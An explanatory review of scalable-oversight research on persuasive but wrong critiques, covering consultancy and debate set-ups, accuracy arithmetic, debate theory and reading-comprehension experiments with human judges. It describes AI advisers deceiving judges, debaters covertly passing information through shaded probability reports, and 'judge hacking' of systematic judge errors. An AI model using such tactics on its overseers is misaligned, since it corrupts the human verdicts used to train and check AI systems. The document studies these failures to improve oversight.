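# Persuasive but wrong critiques and the human judges they mislead

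## What a persuasive but wrong critique is, and how its effect on a judge is measured

A critique is a written argument that an answer or text is wrong, flawed or misleading. The critic who writes it may be a person or an AI model. The judge, who usually knows less about the subject than the critic, reads the critique and gives a verdict on the work. The judge is normally a person, but some experiments use a weaker AI model instead. A critique is persuasive but wrong when its objection is mistaken but still convinces the judge that the work is bad. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens because AI developers want to use AI critics to help people check AI output.

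The claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons is true. Voyager 2 flew past in 1989, no other craft has been there, and astronomers had counted 14 moons by 2023. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had ChatGPT explain why the claim was false. The explanation cites Wikipedia and treats proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft has already visited. It also treats the count of 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". A second reading reveals both errors, but a judge who knows nothing about Neptune and reads the explanation only once could mark the claim false, because the date is right, there is a source, and the tone is even.

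That judge is hypothetical, since Si and colleagues printed the paragraph beside another that defended the claim. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on real readers, who rated headlines before and after seeing an AI system's comment. Their belief in a true headline fell further when the system gave reasons for calling it false than when it only labeled it "false".

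A false rejection is a verdict that sound work is flawed, and a false acceptance is a verdict that flawed work is sound. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous in this field because either verdict can count as the positive one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, a false positive is an endorsement of a wrong answer and a false negative is a fabricated objection to a right one. A reader who thinks of critics as flaw detectors would expect the reverse.

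A rebuttal is a reply that answers the specific points of an opposing argument or critique. In March 2026, the Spanish news agency EFE had to rebut Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, which had attributed images EFE published of a bombed school in Minab, Iran, to a 2021 attack in Kabul. EFE answered that geolocation placed the images in Minab, and Grok then posted a correction with the coordinates, according to El Mostrador's *El día que la agencia EFE salió a desmentir a Grok* (2026). Chandra (2026) found in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* that Grok had given three conflicting accounts of a video of the school attack. Someone who asked once and got a confident answer would have had no sign of the conflict.

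AI developers care about the judge's errors because they train models on human verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the predictor rates highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training merely teaches the model to sound truthful. Research on how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors is called scalable oversight. Much of it assumes that people and weaker models can criticise an answer more easily than they can produce one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call that assumption fundamental in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and add that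 when a critique is itself hard to assess, a critique of the critique can help. If a critic misleads the raters, the model being trained learns from the critic's mistakes.

### The set-ups

Most experiments use one of a few arrangements. One is consultancy, in which, as Michael and colleagues define it, the judge sees two possible answers to a question and talks with a single adviser, the consultant. The experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, which is the wrong one half the time, and nobody argues against the consultant. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert addresses one rater. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use of a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer as being in the same position as the judge.

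In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) recommends it as the more demanding baseline for new oversight methods.

In debate, two advisers defend opposite answers and can reply to each other before the judge decides. Experimenters usually try not to give the judge more to read in a debate than with a single consultant. Michael and colleagues allowed a consultant twice the length per turn of each debater, so that a round held the same amount of argument in both set-ups.

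In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the sides answer each other. Double consultancy separates these two differences by giving the judge a case for each answer from advisers who neither see nor answer each other's arguments. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must then come from the rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses the size of that advantage to measure how well debaters refute each other and how much the judge relies on refutation.

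### Accuracy, the deception rate and the break-even point

Let p be the probability that the adviser is right, aR the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right, and aW the judge's accuracy when the adviser is wrong. Over many cases the judge's accuracy is

A = p·aR + (1 − p)·aW

The deception rate, 1 − aW, is the share of wrong verdicts among cases where the adviser is on the wrong side. Some of those judges would have erred without advice, so the deception rate overstates how many errors the adviser caused.

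Most consultancy studies fix p at one half. Khan and colleagues do so by running every consultancy twice, once for each answer, and averaging. One of the researchers behind the debate experiments gave a good reason for this in a comment on Roger's essay: an even split makes the accuracies of different set-ups comparable. The researcher added that it was never meant as a way of answering questions in practice. Accuracy at p = ½ describes how well a judge resists a wrong adviser, but it doesn't measure how often real critics are wrong. It can also hide differences in resistance. A judge with aR = 0.90 and aW = 0.60 scores 0.75 at an even split, and so does a judge with aR = 1.00 and aW = 0.50. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, the first judge scores 0.87 and the second 0.95.

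To know whether advice helps at all, one needs the judge's accuracy without it, a0. Advice helps when

p·aR + (1 − p)·aW > a0

Subtracting aW from both sides gives p·(aR − aW) > a0 − aW. As long as the judge does better with a right adviser than with a wrong one, aR − aW is positive, and dividing by it gives the break-even point:

p > (a0 − aW) / (aR − aW)

Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Take aR = 0.90 and aW = 0.60. A judge who scores 0.70 alone gains from the adviser if p exceeds 0.10/0.30, or one third. A judge who scores 0.80 alone needs an adviser who is right more than 0.20/0.30 of the time, or two thirds. A consultancy experiment with an even split would report 75% accuracy for both judges, although the advice helped the first and harmed the second. So the better the judge is alone, the more reliable the critic has to be. (The invented aW is not far-fetched: when Michael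 and colleagues' human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judges 40% of the time.)

The condition that aR exceeds aW can fail. In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with GPT-4 consultants that defended the wrong answer than with those that defended the right one, apparently because the model was bad at lying. In such a case aW exceeds aR, and more truthful advice lowers the score.

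*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that measuring a0 requires recording what judges believe before a debate. Its human judges improved from 41% accuracy to about 58%, a final figure that would look poor without the starting one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, raise a different problem. If only the adviser can read the source text, even a biased adviser gives the judge information that an unassisted judge lacks. Beating a0 then shows that the judge learned something, but not necessarily that the judge resisted a false argument.

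Unaided accuracy, a0, can also differ between the questions an adviser gets right and those it gets wrong, because the adviser may err on the questions that people find hard. Unaided participants in Si and colleagues' study scored 0.61 on the claims that ChatGPT got right and 0.49 on those it got wrong. It is therefore better to compare each group's aided score with its own unaided score. ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy to 0.87 on the first group, a gain of 0.26, and lowered it to 0.35 on the second, a loss of 0.14. The break-even point is where p × 0.26 equals (1 − p) × 0.14, at p = 0.35. Using the overall unaided score of 0.59 for both groups would have put it at 0.46.

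When an adviser is usually right, improving on one's own unaided score is a weak test of a judge. A judge who agrees with everything has aR = 1 and aW = 0, so A = p. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this OpenTrust and observe that it would score very well with today's mostly truthful models while providing no oversight. To beat such a judge, a sceptical one needs p·aR + (1 − p)·aW > p, or equivalently p < aW / (1 − aR + aW). For the invented judge with 0.90 and 0.60, the limit is 6/7, or about 0.86. Above that, the judge would be right more often by always agreeing. A test in which the adviser is right half the time cannot reveal this problem, because always agreeing then scores only 50%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore used a model that was right on three questions in four. Their participants improved from 0.55 to 0.71 with its help but still fell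 short of the model's own 0.75.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer a measure that omits p. Their agent score difference compares how much the judge believes an adviser arguing for the truth with how much the judge believes one arguing for the falsehood. If the judge gives the truthful adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 and the liar's answer 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In the notation above, the nearest equivalent is to compare aR with 1 − aW. This measure is sensible for training, where the question is whether the judge believes advisers more when they are honest. Someone deciding whether to heed a particular critic still needs an estimate of p.

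### Arguing for an answer and attacking a text

The advisers in consultancy and debate argue for an answer, whereas a critic attacks a given text. The tasks overlap, because anyone who defends one of two answers will tend to attack the other, but most of the evidence is about arguing for an answer.

When a judge chooses between two answers and one is right, a deceived judge both accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. When the judge reviews a single text, a wrong verdict either accepts a flawed text or rejects a sound one. If a critic attacks every text, it is right exactly when the text is flawed, so p is the share of flawed texts. The deception rate is then the rate at which the judge rejects sound texts, and 1 − aR is the rate at which the judge accepts flawed ones. If one text in ten is flawed, the invented judge, whose accuracy is 0.90 when the critic is right and 0.60 when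 it is wrong, scores 0.63 overall. That is worse than the 0.70 the judge scored alone, and 36 of the 37 errors in every hundred verdicts are rejections of sound texts.

This arithmetic does not apply when the critic may also approve a text, because p then depends on how often the critic's verdicts are right, not only on the share of flawed texts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI models filled every role and critics could agree or object. Wrong endorsements outnumbered fabricated objections in each pairing. A reviewer told to find fault might well show the opposite pattern.

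A false critique should be easier to write than a false case, because a consultant with the wrong answer has to make one particular falsehood fit the evidence, while a critic can raise a doubt without offering an alternative. But a reviewer usually has the text and can check the disputed passage, which the judges in Michael and colleagues' and Khan and colleagues' experiments could not do. It is hard to say in advance which difference matters more, so a deception rate from consultancy is at best a rough guide to how often critics cause false rejections. Studies of short factual claims fall between consultancy and critique, since telling a reader that a headline is false both answers a question and criticises a text.

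Critiques of a text also need their own standard of wrongness. In consultancy, the experimenter knows which answer is correct, and whoever defends the other one is wrong. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark made by planting false statements in human-written reviews of scientific papers, counts a reviewer's claim as hallucinated if the paper does not support it or if it misdescribes the paper. That standard works for objections to what a text contains, but less well for objections that it leaves out something important. Reading the text can confirm that a fact is missing, but not that the fact is true or that it would change a reader's conclusion. The standard also misses a reviewer who accurately describes a real but trivial fault and concludes from it that the whole work is unsound.

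## Theory: when a rebuttal should expose a false critique, and when it cannot

A rebuttal can refute ChatGPT's explanation of the Neptune claim in one sentence, by pointing out that a proposed mission has not visited anything. A judge can check this without knowing any astronomy. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way of supervising AI systems that depends on most lies being this easy to refute. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They added that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and much of the later theory concerns settings where it may not.

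### The debate game

In the original version of debate, two debaters each choose an answer and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob rebuts this by pointing out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before hearing Bob's rebuttal would have accepted a persuasive but wrong critique. Each debater attacks the point on which the other's case now depends, and the exchange ends when one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

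Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a dispute narrows. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, too many for the judge to count. Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give a separate count for each half of the range, and if her total was false, at least one of these counts is false too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds. Alice has to defend a false count in every round if she lied at the start, but Bob cannot win if all her counts are true.

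Irving and colleagues state the general result in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Write H(q, x) = 1 if judge H accepts Alice's statement x about question q. A lone adviser only has to find one such x. In a debate with a single reply, Alice needs more:

there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every". If both sides play optimally, a judge whose computing time grows only as a power of the question's length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way. With only one adviser, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. Both results assume that the judge checks correctly. A human judge who accepts a false explanation of the Neptune claim has already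 violated that assumption, and a reply y helps only if the judge reacts to it as H should.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters chose. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% with random pixels, though random pixels are a weak comparison. A later experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added consultancy and gave each set-up the same freedom to select pixels. When the judge was fixed, consultancy got worse as the adviser became more capable, but debate did not. Even so, debate barely beat an ensemble of the judge's own verdicts over random sets of pixels, and when the judge was trained too, debate was only about as effective as consultancy.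 The opponent seemed mainly to stop the adviser from exploiting the judge's quirks, which is useful but isn't the step-by-step refutation that the theory describes.

### What the game needs

The dispute has to end at something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues add that the evidence a debater reveals must be genuine. For example, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. A critique that relies on a private conversation has no such end point. The same is true of a complaint that a text misleads through many small choices of emphasis, since no single choice decides the matter. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that one side summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works when the considerations can simply be added together, and that it is unclear whether it works otherwise.

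The two sides also need to be about equally able, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. A developer can arrange this by having one model play both sides, but an author answering an AI critic alone has no guarantee of being equally able. Even with equal ability, the honest side in the original theory might have to simulate an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

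The judge's errors must also not favour one side. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects to rebut it.

Their rules also let a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. This keeps debates short, because the honest side doesn't have to answer everything, but it doesn't suit every critique. If a reviewer makes five objections and the author disproves one, the reviewer loses, even though any of the other four might be enough to justify rejecting the text. Irving and colleagues point out that a human judge may make the opposite error and keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that a weaker one was misleading. When a case combines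 several weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

In their original game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign each debater an answer. A reviewer told to find fault is in much the same position as a debater assigned the wrong answer.

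### What economists found about interested parties

Decades earlier, the economists Milgrom and Roberts studied a related problem in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), in which a decision-maker depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold facts but can't invent them, for instance because the decision-maker can verify what they report. One interested party is then enough to inform a sophisticated decision-maker. For example, a seller has a reason to disclose everything except the very worst if the buyer knows what information the seller must have and assumes the worst about anything left out.

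A naive decision-maker who takes each report at face value can't do this, but competition between informed parties can help. Suppose their interests conflict so much that whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, at least one party would prefer the choice that full information supports. That party gains by reporting the missing facts, so even a naive decision-maker ends up with the right choice. This is encouraging for disputes about omission, but the result assumes that nobody fabricates facts, so it doesn't cover a critic who invents a source. It also assumes that the decision-maker draws the right conclusion once the facts are out.

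Glazer and Rubinstein, in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), studied debates in which the listener doesn't have time to hear everything. In their example, five equally important considerations each favour one of two options, and the right option is the one favoured by at least three. The debaters know all five and can't misstate them, but the listener can hear only two. If one side speaks alone and names two considerations, the listener's best rule gives the wrong result in four of the 32 possible combinations. If one side names a consideration and the other replies with one of its own, the best rule gives the wrong result in three.

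Under such a rule, the strength of a rebuttal depends on what it rebuts, even though all five considerations carry equal weight. For example, the listener might accept only consideration 2 as an answer to consideration 1, but either 3 or 5 as an answer to 2. The remaining errors come only from the limit on length. A debater with only considerations 1 and 2 in favour can name 1 and win, because the only acceptable answer is 2, which also favours that debater.

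A judge may also reach the correct verdict but come away with a slanted picture of other matters. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that debaters can still choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. They study a debate in which one side reports the probability of each step of a computation and the other side may stop at any step and object. The judge tolerates small inaccuracies in these reports, so a debater can shade every report slightly, still win, and use the shading to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the paper adds a check for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. The result is mathematical and doesn't show that human judges would absorb the slant, but it does mean the accuracy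 of verdicts is an incomplete test of a debate.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose a critic claims that an engineering report is unsound and supports this with a chain of one hundred calculations. The critic's conclusion is false and exactly one calculation is wrong, but neither the critic nor the report's author can tell which. If the author must pick one calculation to dispute and chooses at random, they will find the error one time in a hundred. The other 99 times, the judge checks a correct calculation and sides with the critic.

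Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the earlier work at OpenAI on how evaluators can get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators don't know. The debate about primes avoids the problem because Bob can work out which half of the range Alice has miscounted. In the engineering case, the author knows that the conclusion is false but not where the reasoning fails.

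The author could reply that the critique contains a mistake they can't find. But if the judge accepted this reply, a dishonest author could use it against any long, sound critique, since the reply would be the same in both cases. Obfuscation is therefore a counterexample to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The critic doesn't need to know where the flaw is, and might have made the mistake innocently.

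*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the problem by requiring less of the honest side. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability but doesn't have to identify a false one. The prover then chooses an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the engineering example, the author could rate each calculation 99% likely to be correct and still reject the conclusion. To win, the critic would have to show that one of those ratings is wrong, which is hard if the critic doesn't know where the error is either. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

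The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A chain of one hundred necessary steps is not stable. If the steps are independent, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the whole chain to 37%. A dishonest estimator could defeat a sound critique by rating every step one percentage point too low, and no single rating would be inaccurate enough for the critic to prove the dishonesty.

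One way to make an argument stable is to support each smaller claim with several independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an online post, examines what happens when the pieces are not independent. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors had already noted that the protocol can't verify independence by putting questions to the judge, and listed this as an open problem. The post deserves some caution, since its author doesn't work on debate protocols and no specialist had checked it. But the difficulty with dependent evidence is familiar from news reporting, where five articles that repeat one agency's story amount to one piece of evidence.

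### When the judge's errors are predictable

The mathematical work allows for a judge who makes random errors. In the 2023 protocol, the judge settles a disputed step by sampling it repeatedly and taking the average. With the constants in the proof, this takes millions of samples when K, which measures how strongly small errors affect the final answer, equals 1. Averaging works because the errors of independent samples tend to cancel. It does not correct a judge who always trusts technical language, because that judge makes the same mistake every time.

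In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the exploitation of a judge's systematic errors "judge hacking". According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that these errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that the judge's accuracy on the worst claims a debater can steer the debate towards matters more than average accuracy. Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of claims and an argument contains fifty claims. If the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one. A debater who can guess which one will try to make the debate end there, so a judge who does very well on randomly chosen questions might still be easy to mislead.

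Voudouris and his co-authors propose a jury as a remedy and stress that the jurors should be diverse. Irving and colleagues had already suggested a majority vote among several judges as one response to belief bias. If independent jurors are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors and 87% with seven. But if a shared bias leaves each juror right only 40% of the time on a claim, a larger jury does worse, and the majority is right 35% of the time with three jurors and 29% with seven. Juries are a remedy only if their members err on different claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested juries and found better results for people than for AI models.

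### An illustration: evidence plus presentation

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A critic tells a judge that a fair text is misleading. Let P be the probability that the judge agrees, and let L be the log-odds of that verdict, ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose that evidence and presentation simply add up:

L = evidence + critic's presentation − defender's presentation

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

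The example sets the evidence at −1.0 for a fair text. The critic's fluency and confidence add 1.5. An equally skilled defender subtracts 1.5, and one half as skilled subtracts 0.75. The last column of the table uses the same numbers for a misleading text, with the evidence at +1.0.

| What the judge hears | Fair text: chance of a wrong verdict | Misleading text: chance of a right verdict |
|---|---|---|
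| Evidence alone | 27% | 73% |
| Critic, no rebuttal | 62% | 92% |
| Critic, rebuttal half as skilled | 44% | 85% |
| Critic, equally skilled rebuttal | 27% | 73% |

The equally skilled rebuttal removes the critic's advantage, but it can't reduce the chance of a wrong verdict below the 27% that the evidence alone produces. To go lower, the defender has to change the evidence. If the rebuttal also supplied a fact worth another −1.0, the chance would fall to 12%.

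Rebuttal protects misleading texts as well as fair ones, so it lowers the rate of correct verdicts on misleading texts from 92% to 73%. With these numbers, adding an equally skilled defender improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 65% of the texts are misleading.

A presentation effect of 1.5 is large. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar additive model to human verdicts on debates that included rebuttals, and found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. If verdicts would otherwise have been evenly split, that is a shift of about 0.35 in log-odds. With 0.35 in place of 1.5, the chance of wrongly condemning the fair text without a rebuttal would be 34%, so the defender would have much less to correct.

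The model leaves out most of what the debate game depends on. It treats evidence and presentation as separate, but a rebuttal that exposes an invented source may make the judge distrust everything else the critic wrote, and the critic's confident tone could then count against the critique. Two fluent advisers may also confuse a judge, whereas in the model their effects cancel out. The model also gives a decisive fact the same weight whether or not the judge understands it, but exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, as Liu and colleagues note.

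## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the text under dispute

Much of the early evidence on whether people recognise a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out comes from experiments with old science-fiction stories. Usually, the advisers read a story of several thousand words that the judge cannot read. Each adviser defends one of two answers to a question about the story and may quote passages to support it. Software marks the quotations that match the story, so advisers can't pass off invented lines as genuine, but they can still describe the rest of the story in any way that suits their case.

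The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading tests. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used only hard questions, which readers with unlimited time had answered correctly but most readers with 45 seconds to search the story had got wrong. Because the stories are fiction, the judge knows almost nothing about them beforehand. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Access to the story stands in for expertise, so the judge, who lacks it, is in the position of someone overseeing a system that knows more than they do.

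These studies are from 2022 to 2024. Their AI advisers, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, are several generations old, so the findings about how well models argue or lie are out of date. The findings about human advisers are less outdated, because people's ability to mislead one another has changed much more slowly.

### One or two turns of argument

The first of these studies gave judges access to the story but too little time to read it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question. They saw either the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the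 arguments.

The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't. For about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers in earlier tests. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. Of 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. They did no better or worse than the workers who used the arguments.

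The two arguments on each question were independent, so this was close to double consultancy, except that the judge could skim the story. Parrish and colleagues suspected that judges also needed to see rebuttals. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), where new writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the more accurate half of a pilot group, answered each question once after reading the arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes and access to the story each time. They could also abstain.

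Judges were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4% of the time before the counter-arguments, and right 72.2% and wrong 20.7% of the time after them. Judges who saw only the story and the excerpts did slightly better on their second decision, with 74.8% right and 17.5% wrong. When Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid unless a judge was at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments. Excluding abstentions, they found no statistically significant effect of the arguments, the counter-arguments or the bonuses on accuracy.

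In a sample that the researchers read closely, 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they attacked. In one published example, which the researchers picked at random, the question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the right answer included the fact that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that this argument was deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent, and it quoted a line that likens the passengers to rabbits in a snare. The masters did set a trap, so the complaint was partly true and a hurried judge could easily have taken it for a refutation, but it didn't show that the masters were bounty hunters.

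Other questions required interpretation, such as judging the mood of a story, and both sides had arguments to make. The researchers thought these questions made the format especially difficult. On plain matters of fact, they saw a strong disadvantage for whoever had to defend the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their results differed. Their debaters always had to expect another round of criticism, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't skim the story. They describe both earlier studies as allowing 90 seconds with the text, but the judges in the two-turn study had five minutes. This strengthens their third reason, because people who can already answer three-quarters of the questions from the story and a few excerpts have less to gain from anyone's argument.

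### Debates between skilled people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to take turns as advisers and judges. An adviser in a debate could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge decided when to stop. GPT-4 replaced the human advisers in some sessions, but the judges were always people.

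| Set-up | Sessions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The researchers also added consultancy partway through, so the judges had more practice with debate. On the other hand, the 84% score for debate is close to the best available, which the researchers put at about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had a mistaken answer key.

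Judges' accuracy in the consultancies varied with the side the consultant defended. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in the other 60% of those cases. If half the human consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% accuracy with the honest ones. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

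Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy falsehood, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, had strong evidence that it was on the wrong side. When GPT-4 was on the right side, nothing comparable happened, and the judge kept doubting it. GPT-4 was also a poor advocate. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. This probably explains why adding an opponent made no detectable difference, since the opponent had few skilful lies to expose and little skill in exposing them. Current models are probably harder to catch.

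Judges were overconfident when they were most sure of their verdicts. In human debates that ended with the judge at least 95% sure, the verdict was right only 88% of the time. In human consultancy, judges were overconfident at lower levels of confidence too.

The scoring rule makes the cost of this visible. If a judge ends by giving the right answer a probability p, after choosing to continue t times, the score is

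S = log₂ p − 0.05t

A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1, while one who gives the right answer a probability of only 5% loses more than four points. The average score was −0.89 in human debate and −1.24 in human consultancy. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the consultancy figure. Judges of human consultants were right about three times in four, but they were so confident in their wrong verdicts that they scored no better than if they had stayed at 50%.

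### More persuasive advisers

Khan and colleagues used AI advisers throughout and tried to make them persuasive. For each turn in their main test with people, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a model standing in for the judge picked the one most likely to win. Twenty-one people judged three-round sessions on 47 questions. They gave 953 verdicts, of which 161 were wrong. The error rate was 22% in consultancy and 12% in debate. People who saw only the questions and answers were wrong 40% of the time.

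Here AI debate beat AI consultancy, unlike in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Better advisers can't be the whole explanation, because Khan and colleagues had also found an advantage for debate in a preliminary run that used an ordinary GPT-4 with no selection of arguments. In that run, they had not yet matched the length of debates and consultancies, and their instructions to the models were different, so it is hard to say what made the difference.

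Their published figures allow a rough estimate of how often consultants misled judges. At least 74% of the judges' errors in consultancy occurred when the consultant argued the wrong side. If half the consultants argued that side, judges gave the wrong verdict in between 33% and 44% of the sessions where they did. This range includes the 40% that Michael and colleagues measured with human consultants. So by late 2023, a model that selected its most persuasive arguments could mislead people about as often as student debaters did.

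Khan and colleagues compared many versions of several models to see how an adviser's persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. This time, most of the judges were other models. They rated each debater by how often it won, much as chess federations rate players. The judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, but rose as debaters did. In both set-ups, persuasion improved the case for the wrong answer, but in debate it improved the case for the right answer more.

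The researchers suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for true answers, so a lone consultant has more room to improve at arguing for false ones. In debate, models were persuasive partly because of how they used evidence. The stronger debaters quoted longer passages and made up fewer quotations. The ratings don't separate debaters who become more persuasive by finding better evidence, which helps a judge, from those who merely sound more certain.

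There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues had people judge two weaker models, on a different set of questions. As consultants, both models misled people less often than GPT-4-Turbo had, and as debaters, both led to less accurate verdicts. Those results match the trend among model judges. However, the two weaker models did about equally well with people, although the model judges had rated one far above the other, so what persuades a model evidently differs somewhat from what persuades a person.

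Pooling verdicts made human judges more accurate in every set-up. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judges' verdicts on a question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, taking the majority of repeated verdicts improved accuracy in debate by four percentage points but slightly lowered it in consultancy. This is what the mathematics of jury voting predicts when jurors share a bias, and repeated verdicts from one model are likely to share most of their biases.

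### Why the judges went wrong

Both teams read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded what contributed to each error. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts that involved each main cause. A verdict can have several causes. A dash means that the category did not apply or that the researchers did not use it.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Michael and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate |
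|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a consultant on the wrong side | 52 | – | 74 | – |
| Adviser on the right side made poor use of the evidence | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or piece of evidence | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 24 | 29 | 3 | 5 |
| Debater on the right side didn't answer the opponent | 0 | 21 | – | 26 |
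| Judge stopped after one round | 8 | 25 | – | – |
| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 8 | 8 | – | – |

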